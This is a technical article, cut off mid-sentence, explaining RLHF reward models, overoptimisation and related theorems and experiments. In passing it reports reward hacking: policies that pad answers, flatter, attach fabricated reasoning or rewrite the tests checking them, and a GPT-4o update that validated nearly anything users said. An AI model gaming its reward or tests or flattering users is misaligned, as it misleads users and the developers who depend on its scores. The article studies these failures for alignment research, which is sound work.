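# Reward models in RLHF: quality, failure modes and reward shaping

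## What a reward model is and how it is used in training

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number, which is higher for answers that people are more likely to prefer. Developers of language models use that number in place of human judgement in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a stage of training that moves a model towards answers people like. RLHF relies on comparisons because nobody can write down a formula for a helpful answer, but most people can say which of two answers is more helpful. People compare answers to tens of thousands of prompts, a reward model learns to reproduce their choices, and it then scores every answer that the language model produces during training.

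RLHF researchers call the language model being trained the *policy* and treat it as a probability distribution $\pi(y \mid x)$ over answers $y$ to a prompt $x$. It starts as a copy of the *reference policy*, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, which is usually a model already trained on written examples to follow instructions. Developers keep the reference policy frozen and measure how far the policy has moved from it.

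### From comparisons to a score

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes the pipeline behind OpenAI's InstructGPT, and later work has mostly kept its outline. About 40 contractors wrote example answers, and OpenAI fine-tuned GPT-3 on them. Contractors then ranked four to nine answers to each of about 33,000 prompts. A ranking of $K$ answers contains $K(K-1)/2$ pairs, so each ranking yielded between 6 and 36 comparisons. To build the reward model, OpenAI took the fine-tuned language model and replaced its final layer, which produces next-word probabilities, with a scalar head, a layer that outputs a single number. The rest of the network started with what the language model had already learned about text.

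Why ask for comparisons when one could ask for marks out of ten? *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) gives the usual reason, which is that marks are inconsistent: one person's seven is another's five. A comparison needs no shared scale. It does need some rule for getting from choices back to numbers, and the standard rule is the Bradley-Terry model, which makes the probability of preferring one answer depend only on the difference in reward:

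$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

If two answers have rewards of 2.0 and 1.0, the difference is 1. Since $\sigma(1) \approx 0.73$, the model predicts that people will choose the higher-scoring answer 73% of the time. Rewards of 102 and 101 give the same prediction.

Training adjusts the network so that the choices people actually made become as probable as possible. With $y_w$ for the answer the annotator chose and $y_l$ for the other one, the loss is

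$$\mathcal{L}(r) = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)\big]$$

In the example, the pair adds about 0.31 to the loss if the annotator chose the answer with reward 2.0, and about 1.31 if the annotator chose the other. In the second case, training pushes the two scores closer together. This happens whether the annotator had a good reason for the choice or clicked the wrong button, because the loss is the same either way.

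The Bradley-Terry model makes an assumption about people's preferences that can be false. If answer A beats B 73% of the time and B beats C 73% of the time, the model requires A to beat C 88% of the time, because the gaps between scores add up. No set of scores can represent a group of annotators who prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. *Lecture 8*, from the researcher Nathan Lambert's online course on RLHF, reviews the classical conditions for representing a person's preferences with one number, including completeness and transitivity, and argues that essentially none hold for preference data. Annotators' preferences drift while they work, depend on framing, and have several dimensions that the reward reduces to one.

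### Optimising against the score

The simplest use of a finished reward model involves no further training. In best-of-$n$ sampling, the developer draws $n$ answers from the reference policy, scores them all and keeps the one with the highest score. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) uses a closed formula for how far this moves the distribution of answers. The KL divergence (the average log-ratio between the new probability of an answer and the old one, in nats) is $\log n - (n-1)/n$, which is about 1.8 nats for $n = 16$ and 10 nats for $n = 60{,}000$. Best-of-$n$ is therefore a mild form of optimisation, and it takes a lot of compute because the developer has to generate $n$ answers for each one kept.

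Reinforcement learning changes the policy's weights instead. InstructGPT used an algorithm called PPO (proximal policy optimisation). *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs*, a survey by Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), describes each new token as an action and the prompt plus the text so far as the situation in which the policy acts, with a reward that is typically zero until the reward model scores the finished answer. A second network, the critic, predicts that score from the unfinished text. If the score is higher than predicted, PPO makes the tokens that led to it more probable, and a clipping rule limits the size of each update.

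Left alone, this would drive the policy towards whatever scores highest, however strange. Developers therefore charge the policy for distance from the reference policy:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\,y \sim \pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

The coefficient $\beta$ sets how much is subtracted from the reward for each nat of KL divergence from the starting model. InstructGPT applied this penalty at each token. One can also maximise the reward subject to a KL divergence of at most $K$, as *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) does. A larger $\beta$ corresponds to a smaller $K$.

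This objective has an exact solution, which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, take as their starting point:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\,\exp\!\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big)$$

Here $Z(x)$ is the number that makes the probabilities for prompt $x$ sum to one. Substituting $r = \beta \log(\pi^*/\pi_{\text{ref}}) + \beta \log Z$ into the objective leaves $\beta \log Z(x) - \beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$ for each prompt. The policy does not affect the first term, and the second reaches its maximum, zero, exactly when $\pi = \pi^*$, so $\pi^*$ is the optimum. The ideal result of RLHF is therefore the reference policy with every answer's probability multiplied by $e^{r/\beta}$ and then renormalised. Real training runs only approximate this, since they stop early and the network is finite, but the formula shows the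 direction in which training moves the policy.

Adding a constant $c$ to the rewards of all answers to a prompt does not change the optimal policy, even if $c$ differs between prompts, because the factor $e^{c/\beta}$ appears in both the numerator and $Z(x)$ and cancels. The Bradley-Terry loss doesn't change either, since it depends only on differences between rewards for the same prompt. Preference data therefore cannot determine the constant, and an answer that scores 3 on one prompt is not necessarily better than an answer that scores 2 on another. Developers usually fix an average by convention. For example, OpenAI shifted InstructGPT's reward model so that the contractors' own demonstrations averaged zero.

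Multiplying all rewards by a factor has the same effect as dividing $\beta$ by that factor, because the solution depends only on the ratio $r/\beta$. Doubling every reward, for example, is equivalent to halving the penalty for moving away from the reference model. A developer who switches to a reward model with a wider spread of scores and leaves $\beta$ unchanged therefore increases the optimisation pressure, perhaps without noticing.

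### How a small error grows

Suppose a prompt has only two possible answers, equally good, and the reference policy gives answer A with probability 10% and answer B with probability 90%. The reward model mistakenly scores A 2 points higher than B, perhaps because A has a confident tone. At $\beta = 0.5$, the odds of A grow by a factor of $e^{4} \approx 55$, from 1:9 to about 6:1, so the optimal policy gives A about 86% of the time. At $\beta = 2$, the factor is only $e^{1} \approx 2.7$, and A reaches about 23%. The reward model's error is the same in both cases, but the optimal policy's KL divergence from the reference policy is about 1.6 nats at $\beta = 0.5$ and 0.07 nats at $\beta = 2$.

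The penalty holds back real improvements as well as undeserved score gains, so $\beta$ should not always be high. If A had deserved its extra 2 points, every number in the example would be the same, because nothing in the formula depends on whether a score is deserved.

Best-of-$n$ reacts a little differently because it uses only the order of the scores, so a bonus of 0.01 would do as much damage here as a bonus of 2. If A ranks first, best-of-16 returns A whenever it appears at least once in 16 draws, which happens about 81% of the time.

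Rare answers are the more worrying case. If the reference policy gives answer A once in 10,000 times and the undeserved bonus is 5, the optimal policy at $\beta = 0.5$ gives A about 69% of the time. A developer who tests the reward model on a few thousand answers sampled from the reference policy will most likely never see A.

### GRPO and DPO

Shao, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *DeepSeekMath*, introduced GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), which saves much of PPO's memory and computation by removing the critic. The policy samples a group of answers to the same prompt, a reward model scores them, and each answer's advantage is its score minus the group mean, divided by the group's standard deviation (*A Review of DeepSeek Models' Key Innovative Techniques*, 2025). In the simplest version, all tokens of an answer share that advantage. Scores of 2, 1, 1 and 0 become roughly +1.4, 0,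 0 and −1.4. The subtraction removes any per-prompt constant, as it should. The division also removes the scale, so scores of 1.02, 1.01, 1.01 and 1.00 produce the same advantages, and a difference that may be pure noise in the reward model counts as much as a full point. *Part I* (2025), the first instalment of a study of reinforcement-learning tricks for reasoning models, points out that this normalisation is a form of reward shaping, meaning a change to the reward before the policy trains on it. GRPO also places the KL term directly in the loss, whereas PPO pipelines usually subtract it from the reward.

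DPO (direct preference optimisation) trains no separate reward model. Rafailov and colleagues rearranged the formula for the optimal policy to express the reward as $\beta \log \big(\pi(y \mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big)$ plus a term that depends only on the prompt. That term cancels in the Bradley-Terry loss, for the reason given above, leaving a loss on preference pairs that contains only the policy and the reference policy. Ordinary supervised training can minimise this loss, and the policy's log-ratio serves as an implicit reward. Imperfect data is still a problem without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the quality of models trained with DPO and similar algorithms also rises and then falls as they move away from the reference policy.

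### Overoptimisation and reward hacking

The policy trains on the *proxy reward*, a score that imperfectly measures what people want. To study the gap between this score and what people want, researchers need a measure they agree to treat as the truth, called the *gold reward*. In experiments, this is often a larger reward model or a stronger judge, because collecting enough human judgments costs too much.

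*Overoptimisation* is the stage of training at which the proxy reward still rises while the gold reward falls. Gao and colleagues measured the typical pattern, in which the gold reward first rises with the proxy and later falls. Lambert distinguishes overoptimisation from overfitting in *Lecture 9* of the same course. An overfitted model does well on its training examples but badly on fresh ones by the same measure, whereas an overoptimised policy earns high proxy reward on fresh prompts too. Holding out more prompts does not reveal the problem, because the proxy reward no longer tracks the goal.

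*Reward hacking* is behaviour that earns proxy reward without the quality the reward was meant to measure. It is identified by reading the answers, which may contain padding, flattery or invented justifications, whereas overoptimisation is a divergence between the proxy and gold reward curves. Reward hacking can occur without overoptimisation. If a policy pads its answers while also getting better, the gold reward can keep rising for a while, and only a reader would notice the padding. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) uses a stricter definition, which requires performance on the true objective to get worse.

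### What "good" means for a reward model

"Better" can refer to any of several properties of a reward model, and a model can have one without the others.

*Accuracy on pairs* is the share of held-out comparisons in which the answer that people chose gets the higher score. InstructGPT's reward models reached 72.4% on annotators whose choices were in the training data and 69.6% on annotators whose choices were not. The annotators agreed with one another only 72.6% of the time, which limits how accurate any model can be. If their choices on a pair are independent draws from a common distribution, the best possible predictor of a single annotator's choice would score between 73% and 84%. It would score 73% if the disagreement is concentrated in pairs where the choice is a coin flip, and 84% if it is spread evenly over all pairs. So 72.4% could be almost the best possible score or more than ten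 points below it, and accuracy alone is not enough to tell which.

A reward model is *calibrated* if the gaps between its scores match actual preference rates under the Bradley-Terry model, so that a one-point difference corresponds to a 73% preference. Multiplying all scores by three ruins calibration but doesn't change accuracy or best-of-$n$ selection. Under the KL-regularised objective, though, it has the same effect as dividing $\beta$ by three. Gao and colleagues had to rescale their proxy scores because their synthetic labels always favoured the better answer, even when it was only slightly better, which made the reward models overconfident.

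*Robustness to irrelevant changes* means that rewording, reformatting or padding an answer without improving it barely changes the score. High accuracy does not guarantee this. If the better answer in most test pairs is also longer, a model that mostly measures length will pass the test.

*Usefulness for training*, the property developers ultimately care about, is whether a policy trained on the scores turns out better. The other three properties are usually measured on a fixed set of answers, the *audit distribution*, while training keeps producing answers that were rare or absent there. Lambert calls reward-model accuracy "a proxy for a proxy". The once-in-10,000 answer above barely affects a reward model's accuracy but can still come to dominate the trained policy's output.

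### Learned scorers, programmatic checks and judges

A reward model goes wrong by generalising badly. It learns patterns that hold in the preference data and applies them to answers unlike any that an annotator saw, where they may not hold. The error comes from training rather than from the code, so no one can find it by reading the code.

Programmatic checks, such as unit tests or comparisons with the known answer to a maths problem, fail in another way, because they cover only what their author specified. Wang and colleagues give the example of a policy that guesses the right final answer and attaches fabricated reasoning, which a check on the final answer cannot distinguish from an honest derivation. A policy acting as an agent with access to files and tools may rewrite the tests themselves. Developers can close such loopholes by changing the check or withdrawing the access. More preference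 data would not help, just as locking the test files would not fix a reward model that overrates long answers.

The recent surveys describe learned reward models, programmatic checks and language-model judges as coexisting, with roughly separate uses. Yang and colleagues find that programmatic checks, which they call verifiable rewards, are used mainly in mathematics, code and the enforcement of output formats. They describe training on preference pairs as still the most common way to learn a reward from labelled data. If the labels come from another language model rather than from people, the reward inherits that model's blind spots, as Wang and colleagues note. An LLM judge, a language model that grades answers directly, sometimes against a written rubric, makes a separate reward model unnecessary, but it is still a learned scorer and can generalise badly like any other. Scalar models are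 also used in mathematics, where process reward models score each step of a solution, which a check on the final answer cannot do. The step labels come from human annotators or, more cheaply but often less accurately, from measuring how often a partial solution leads to a correct result.

Surveys of published papers are weak evidence about what large developers run in private, but one production case is on record. Lambert relays OpenAI's account of its April 2025 GPT-4o update, which used several reward signals, including one from a reward model trained on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. During reinforcement learning, that signal outweighed the primary rewards. OpenAI withdrew the update within days because the model had begun to validate nearly anything users told it.

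## Mathematical results on optimising an imperfect reward

The theorems in this section apply to every error that meets their conditions, whereas each worked example so far traced the effects of a single error. Most of the theorems assume exact optimisation, so they describe the policy that training moves towards, but training may not reach that policy.

### A small average error can still ruin the policy

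A reward model's average error over the reference policy's answers, like its accuracy, puts almost no limit on the damage that rare answers can do. Suppose every ordinary answer to a prompt has a gold reward of 0, and the reward model scores all of them correctly. The reference policy also gives one bad answer with a small probability $q$. Its gold reward is −5, but the reward model scores it at $\beta \log(1/q)$. Under a KL penalty, the optimal policy multiplies the odds of the bad answer by $1/q$, so about half of its answers are bad and its mean gold reward is about −2.5.

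The reward model's mean error over the reference policy's answers is $q(\beta\log(1/q) + 5)$. At $\beta = 0.5$ this is about 0.001 for $q = 10^{-4}$ and about $1.4 \times 10^{-7}$ for $q = 10^{-8}$, and the policy ends up equally bad in both cases. So no mean error above zero is small enough to guarantee a good policy. Theorists call this an error-regret mismatch, where regret is how much less gold reward a policy gets than the best available policy.

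Limiting the scores helps only if $\beta$ is also large. If all scores for a prompt lie within $B$ points of each other, the optimal policy can multiply the odds of one answer relative to another by at most $e^{B/\beta}$. For a spread of 10 points, this factor is nearly 500 million at $\beta = 0.5$ but only 148 at $\beta = 2$.

The example shows what is possible but not how often it happens. But Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) find in *Correlated Proxies* that in many realistic cases of reward hacking, the proxy differs from the true reward by arbitrarily large amounts in some situations. They conclude that a usable theory has to allow for such gaps in situations the reference policy rarely encounters.

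### Light-tailed and heavy-tailed errors

Whether a KL penalty can contain these errors depends on how fast large errors become rare. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) write the proxy reward as $U = V + X$, where $V$ is the gold reward and $X$ is the error, and study their distributions over the reference policy's answers. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding $x$ shrinks more slowly than every exponential $e^{-ax}$ with $a > 0$. Power laws are heavy-tailed, and normal distributions are light-tailed.

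Their first result is that if the proxy reward is heavy-tailed, some policy achieves any mean score one cares to name at a KL divergence as small as one likes. To construct it, choose a high threshold $t$ and raise the total probability of answers scoring above $t$ to $c/t$, keeping their relative probabilities the same. The mean score rises by about $c$ or more, because a fraction $c/t$ of answers now score at least $t$. The KL cost is roughly

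$$\frac{c}{t}\,\log\frac{1}{P(U > t)}$$

For a heavy tail, the logarithm grows more slowly than $t$, so the cost goes to zero as $t$ increases. For an exponential tail the logarithm grows in proportion to $t$ and the cost stays put. With $c = 10$:

| Threshold $t$ | New probability of scoring above $t$ | KL cost if $P(U>t)=t^{-3}$ | KL cost if $P(U>t)=e^{-t}$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.1% | 0.02 nats | 10 nats |
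| 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 0.0003 nats | 10 nats |

These policies barely differ from the reference policy. If the gold reward is light-tailed, its mean can barely change at such a small KL divergence, so the score rises sharply while quality barely changes. No value of $\beta$ prevents this, because the reward minus the penalty can grow without limit at any $\beta$. The result also applies to language models because generation only appends tokens and the reward depends only on the finished text.

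The proof shows only that these policies exist. Kwa and colleagues note that a real run may never reach them, because its outcome depends on the training dynamics. They also point out that the problem cannot occur if the reward is bounded or light-tailed.

Their second, more encouraging result is that if $V$ and $X$ are light-tailed and independent, and $V$ has no upper limit, the gold reward of the optimal policy grows without limit as $\beta$ falls towards zero. The optimal policy weights each answer by $e^{U/\beta} = e^{V/\beta}e^{X/\beta}$. Because $V$ and $X$ are independent, the second factor has no effect on the distribution of $V$, so the policy improves $V$ exactly as much as if it had optimised $V$ alone at the same $\beta$. For example, if $V$ and $X$ are normal with standard deviations 1 and 2, then at $\beta = 0.5$ the score rises by 10 points, 2 of which come from $V$, and the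 KL divergence is 10 nats. Optimising $V$ directly would give the same 2 points at a KL divergence of 2 nats. The error therefore adds 8 nats of KL divergence in this example but does not reduce the gain in $V$.

Most of the work is done by independence, and weaker conditions that sound sufficient are not. Kwa and colleagues give an example in which $V$ is standard normal and the reward model errs only on middling answers, those with $V$ between −1 and 1. There its error is normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 2. This reward model is unbiased at every level of quality, and its errors are light-tailed. Yet among answers that score above 5, the middling ones outnumber the truly excellent ones by more than 10,000 to one. Selecting for ever higher scores therefore never gets the average $V$ above 1. (Kwa and colleagues give the limit as 0. It should be 1, because a normal tail favours the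 answers that need the least luck, but their point survives the correction.)

Kwa and colleagues examined the tails of the score distributions of two real reward models, a small one based on Pythia 1.4B and a medium-sized one, Starling 7B-alpha. Starling's scores for 16,000 answers from Llama 7B-chat looked roughly normal, with the longer tail on the low side. On random strings of tokens, the small model's scores also looked normal, while Starling's were ambiguous. Sampling rarely reaches extreme answers, so they also ran an automated search for token sequences with high scores. The best sequence was so improbable that giving it 1% of the time would increase a policy's KL divergence by about 13 nats and its mean reward by less than 0.03 points. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* adds a little evidence from a 70B reward model, whose scores for 8,192 answers to each of four prompts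 all leaned towards the low side.

So the upper tails look light in the samples examined so far, but a sample of 16,000 answers is too small to characterise one-in-a-million answers. These samples also measure scores rather than errors, which nobody can observe without knowing the gold reward. Light tails also don't explain why Gao and colleagues saw the gold reward fall under heavy optimisation. Kwa and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that error and quality are not independent, so the features that earn undeserved score also make answers worse.

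### Defining reward hacking by correlation

Laidlaw and colleagues start from the idea that people choose a proxy because it tracks the goal in familiar situations. They call a reward a proxy if it has a positive correlation $\rho$ with the gold reward over the behaviour of the reference policy. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for such a proxy earns a lower gold reward than the reference policy. In one of their examples, a few autonomous cars in a traffic simulator try to raise average speed, which goes with shorter commutes under normal driving. The optimised cars block the on-ramps, so highway traffic flows freely while everybody on the ramps is stuck.

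The definition excludes rewards that never tracked the goal, so optimising the negative of the gold reward isn't reward hacking, even though it is harmful. Padding responses doesn't count either if the policy still improves on the reference policy.

The correlation gives a guarantee. Write $\Delta$ for a policy's gain in mean reward over the reference policy and $s$ for the standard deviation of a reward over the reference policy's answers. Then

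$$\frac{\Delta_{\text{gold}}}{s_{\text{gold}}} \;\ge\; \frac{1}{\rho}\left(\frac{\Delta_{\text{proxy}}}{s_{\text{proxy}}} - \sqrt{(1-\rho^2)\,\chi^2}\right), \qquad \chi^2 = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\!\left[\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} - 1\right]$$

The quantity $\chi^2$ is the chi-squared divergence, another measure of how far the policy has moved. To derive the bound, we rescale both rewards to mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and split the proxy into $\rho$ times the gold reward plus a remainder. The remainder has variance $1-\rho^2$ and is the only part of the proxy that can rise without the gold reward rising. By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, moving from the reference policy to $\pi$ changes the mean of any quantity by at most its standard deviation times $\sqrt{\chi^2}$. Subtracting the remainder's largest possible change from the proxy gain and dividing by $\rho$ gives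 the bound.

The bound stops guaranteeing any improvement at fairly small $n$. With a correlation of 0.8 and normally distributed proxy scores, best-of-16 raises the proxy by 1.77 standard deviations and has a chi-squared divergence of about 7.3, which guarantees a gold gain of 0.19 standard deviations. At best-of-32 the bound guarantees no gain. If the two rewards are jointly normal, the actual gain from best-of-16 is 1.41 standard deviations, and it keeps growing with $n$. The bound is so much lower because the theorem covers the worst remainder compatible with the correlation, and a typical remainder may be far less harmful.

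Its more useful contribution is an argument about which penalty to use. KL divergence depends on the logarithm of the ratio $\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}}$, whereas chi-squared divergence depends on the ratio itself. In the earlier example, where a policy raises one answer's probability from 1 in 10,000 to 69%, the KL divergence is only 5.7 nats but the chi-squared divergence is over 4,700. Differentiating the two objectives shows that the factor by which the optimal policy multiplies an answer's probability grows exponentially with the score under a KL penalty, but only linearly under a chi-squared penalty, where it is zero for answers below a cut-off.

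Limiting chi-squared divergence also bounds the possible gain in proxy reward when the scores are heavy-tailed, as long as their variance is finite. This follows from the same Cauchy-Schwarz step. The two power-law policies in the table above have almost no KL divergence, but their chi-squared divergences are about a million and a hundred million.

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, extend the idea to Rényi divergences, a family with an adjustable order $\alpha$. As $\alpha$ approaches 1, the Rényi divergence becomes the KL divergence, and at order 2 it equals $\log(1+\chi^2)$. They assume that the chance of a score beyond $t$ falls at least as fast as $e^{-t^\theta}$, up to constants, where $\theta$ below 1 allows heavy tails. Under this assumption, bounding the Rényi divergence keeps the expected proxy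 reward finite, and the reward from best-of-$n$ grows no faster than about $(\log n)^{1/\theta}$. The assumption excludes power laws such as $t^{-3}$, which still require the variance argument. Bounding the proxy reward also doesn't guarantee quality. As motivation, Zhang and colleagues cite Kwa and colleagues for heavy tails in reward-model scores, but Kwa and colleagues measured light tails.

The experimental evidence for replacing the KL penalty with a chi-squared penalty in RLHF is weak. Laidlaw and colleagues used a large reward model as gold and a smaller one as proxy, and tuned the strength of each penalty separately. The reference policy had a gold reward of 16.37, and training without a penalty reduced it to 9.16. Training with the KL penalty gave a median of 16.81 over five runs, and the chi-squared penalty gave 16.94. Having a penalty therefore mattered far more than the choice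 between the two, and the difference of 0.13 between them could easily be chance, since the KL runs had a standard deviation of 0.27.

Their larger gains came from tasks with many steps, where they penalised changes in the situations a policy reaches as well as in the actions it takes. In a simulated insulin-dosing task, small changes in each dose added up to very different glucose levels, and penalising only the actions failed to improve on the reference policy. The two kinds of penalty are the same for a chatbot that gives a single answer, but they differ for agents that use tools or hold long conversations.

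### How much improvement the data can support

No penalty can supply information that the preference data lacks. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* puts a number on this limit. In its model, every possible answer has an independent gold reward, drawn from a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$. A prompt makes each answer relevant with probability $p$. Annotators compare $M$ pairs, which the developer picks without knowing the rewards or the future prompt. The reference policy knows nothing about the rewards, so it earns $\mu$ on average. A trained policy that sees all the comparisons and stays within a KL budget of $K$ nats can gain at most

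$$\Delta \le \sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}$$

The proof bounds the gain twice, once by the budget and once by the data. For the budget, compare the world in which the trained policy picks the answer with the world in which the reference policy does. They differ only in that choice, so the KL divergence between them is at most $K$. A standard inequality states that the mean of any quantity $f$ in the first world is at most this divergence plus $\log \mathbb{E}[e^f]$ in the second. Let $f$ be $t$ times the chosen answer's reward above $\mu$. In the second world the choice ignores the rewards, so this is an ordinary normal variable and $\log \mathbb{E}[e^f]$ is at most $t^2\sigma^2/2$. Dividing by $t$ gives

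$$\Delta \le \frac{K}{t} + \frac{t\sigma^2}{2}$$

for every positive $t$. The best choice, $t = \sqrt{2K}/\sigma$, gives $\Delta \le \sigma\sqrt{2K}$.

The data contain $M$ comparisons, which involve at most $2M$ different answers. The comparisons give no information about any other answer, so picking one earns $\mu$ on average. Any gain over $\mu$ has to come from compared answers that are relevant to the prompt, of which there are at most $2pM$ on average. At best, the policy picks the best of these. The maximum of $N$ normal variables exceeds their mean by at most $\sigma\sqrt{2\log N}$ on average, and extending that calculation to a random $N$ bounds the average gain by $\sigma\sqrt{2\log(1+2pM)}$.

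With $\sigma = 1$, $p = 0.01$ and $M = 300{,}000$, the logarithm is about 8.7, so the data cap the gain near 4.2 standard deviations. Increasing the KL budget beyond 8.7 nats (best-of-$n$ with $n$ around 16,000) cannot raise the bound. Doubling the number of comparisons would add only 0.16 standard deviations to the cap, and doubling the cap would take about $6 \times 10^{16}$ comparisons. Nobody knows $p$ in practice, but because it appears inside the logarithm, a tenfold error in $p$ shifts the useful budget by only 2.3 nats.

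A matching construction shows that the formula has the right form. Annotators compare every pair among about $\sqrt{2M}$ answers, which reveals their full ranking. A policy that draws a random subset of the relevant answers, sized to fit the KL budget, and picks the best then gains roughly $\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K, \log(p\sqrt{2M})\}}$ when $K$ and $\log(p\sqrt{2M})$ are both large. The upper bound holds unchanged for noisy labels that follow the Bradley-Terry model. The lower bound keeps its form, with a constant that depends on the amount of noise, because each answer takes part in many comparisons and its share of wins averages out the noise.

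The bound explains why gains in gold reward level off, but not why gold reward then falls. In this setting, the ideal proxy scores each answer at its expected gold reward given the data, and optimising that proxy harder never lowers the expected gold reward. Overoptimisation must therefore come from reward models that use their data less well than the ideal proxy does.

The same paper tests the formula with a 70B reward model as gold and proxies of 0.6B, 1.7B and 4B parameters. The gold model labelled up to 300,000 pairs of answers to 1,000 prompts. For each training-set size, the researchers optimised against the proxy on 128 new prompts, with 8,192 sampled answers per prompt, and recorded the highest gold reward reached. They used best-of-$n$ and a reweighting of the sampled answers that imitates the KL-regularised optimum, without training a policy.

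With noiseless labels, a line in $\sqrt{\log M}$ explained 97 to 99% of the variation in peak gold reward. For the 0.6B proxy under best-of-$n$, it explained 99.2%, compared with 80% for a line in $\sqrt{M}$ and 57% for a line in $M$. A line in $\log M$ did almost as well, at 99.0%, because $\sqrt{\log M}$ and $\log M$ are almost linearly related between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. For the two larger proxies, $\sqrt{\log M}$ fitted better than $\log M$ by a statistically significant margin. When label noise flipped about a third of the preferences, the line in $\sqrt{\log M}$ explained 95 or 96% of the variation, and $\log M$ fitted very slightly better for the 0.6B proxy.

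This is good evidence that returns to preference data diminish steeply, but much weaker evidence for the theorem's explanation. In the theorem, a policy gains nothing from answers that no annotator compared, yet the evaluation used only new prompts with new answers. The proxies did well there because neural networks generalise between similar answers, which the theorem represents by the single number $p$. The experiment also used each training answer in just one pair. Taken literally, the theorem's model would then cap the gain at $0.56\sigma$ no matter how many pairs there were. The training sets also grew by adding prompts, with 300 pairs for each, so the smallest set covered two prompts and the largest 1,000. Some of the benefit attributed to more comparisons may therefore come from more varied prompts.

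### Accurate scores that teach slowly

All of these results concern the outcome of optimisation. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) examines how long optimisation takes to make progress, and finds that the reward model's accuracy alone doesn't determine this. The paper adds a second factor, *reward variance*, which is the variance of the reward model's scores over the current policy's answers to a prompt. It is low when the reward model barely distinguishes between those answers.

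Suppose a policy chooses among four answers, and two reward models are available to train it:

| Answer | Probability | Gold reward | Scores from model P | Scores from model Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Excellent | 10% | 1 | 0.02 | 1 |
| Fair | 45% | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0 |
| Poor | 45% | 0 | 0 | 0.1 |
| Gibberish | almost 0% | −1 | −1 | −1 |

Model P ranks all six pairs of answers correctly, while model Q gets one wrong. But nearly all of P's reward range separates gibberish from everything else, and the policy never writes gibberish, so P's reward variance is about 0.00004, against 0.083 for Q. If the policy has one adjustable parameter per answer and follows the exact gradient, its gold reward at first rises about 36 times as fast under Q as under P.

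The general theorem gives a minimum time for the mean reward, whether gold or proxy, to rise by a fixed amount. This minimum is proportional to the average reward variance to the power $-1/3$, so making the variance 1,000 times smaller makes the minimum time 10 times longer. The proof starts with policies that compute probabilities with a softmax, as language models do, for which the gradient shrinks with the reward variance. A small gradient could still grow quickly, so Razin and colleagues show that the higher derivatives shrink too, which keeps the policy on the plateau.

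A second theorem shows that, for any starting policy, there is a perfectly accurate reward model that trains it arbitrarily slowly and an almost entirely inaccurate one that trains it fast. A third shows that which of two reward models works better can depend on the starting policy. These two theorems assume a separate parameter for every possible answer, and all three assume exact gradients and infinitesimally small steps. They don't apply to best-of-$n$, where a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal because only the ranking of answers matters.

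Multiplying P's scores by 50 would solve the problem in the example if the gradients were exact. But real training estimates the gradient from a limited number of samples, and when the true gradient is tiny, the estimate may be mostly noise, which the multiplication also amplifies. Razin and colleagues report that rescaling didn't change the pattern in preliminary experiments. GRPO's normalisation involves the same trade-off.

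In their main experiment, Razin and colleagues trained a 2.8B model with each of several reward models, after putting the scores on a common scale. Another reward model served as the gold reward. One of the reward models used for training ranked answers exactly as the gold reward did but compressed the gaps between their scores. Despite its perfect accuracy, training with it raised the gold reward more slowly than training with less accurate reward models. After one pass through the prompts, the gain in gold reward had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance and 0.94 with an average of variance and accuracy. These correlations illustrate the theorem but shouldn't be taken as estimates for reward models in general, because the experiment used only a handful of reward models, one of them designed to demonstrate the effect.

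For the first couple of passes, training on one of the proxies raised the gold reward faster than training on the gold reward itself. But with longer training on the proxy, the gold reward levelled off sooner and could fall. High variance is also not enough by itself. Among four public reward models that Razin and colleagues tried on several policies, the one with the highest variance produced the largest increase in its own score, but it was too inaccurate for the gold reward to rise correspondingly.

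## Experiments in which one model stands in for the human

Theorems describe how an imperfect reward could affect a policy, but finding out how real reward models affect one requires a training run. Human graders are too expensive to consult throughout such a run, so Gao and colleagues used a model's scores as the ground truth instead.

In these experiments, a large reward model, called the gold model, replaces the human annotators. It scores pairs of answers, and the higher-scoring answer in each pair counts as the preferred one. Researchers train proxy reward models, usually much smaller, on these preferences, optimise a policy against one of them, and then grade the policy's answers with the gold model. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023), which tests ensembles in this design, justifies the size difference by arguing that human preferences are too complex for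 a real reward model to capture fully, and that a small proxy should fall short of a large gold model in a similar way.

### The curves of Gao and colleagues

Gao and colleagues used InstructGPT's 6B reward model as the gold model, in place of human labellers. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers. They kept 10% of the pairs for validation and trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on the rest. They optimised a 1.2B policy with best-of-$n$ or PPO, mostly without a KL penalty, then shifted all scores so that the reference policy's average score was zero.

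With $d$ for the square root of the KL divergence from the reference policy, two formulas fitted the gold reward:

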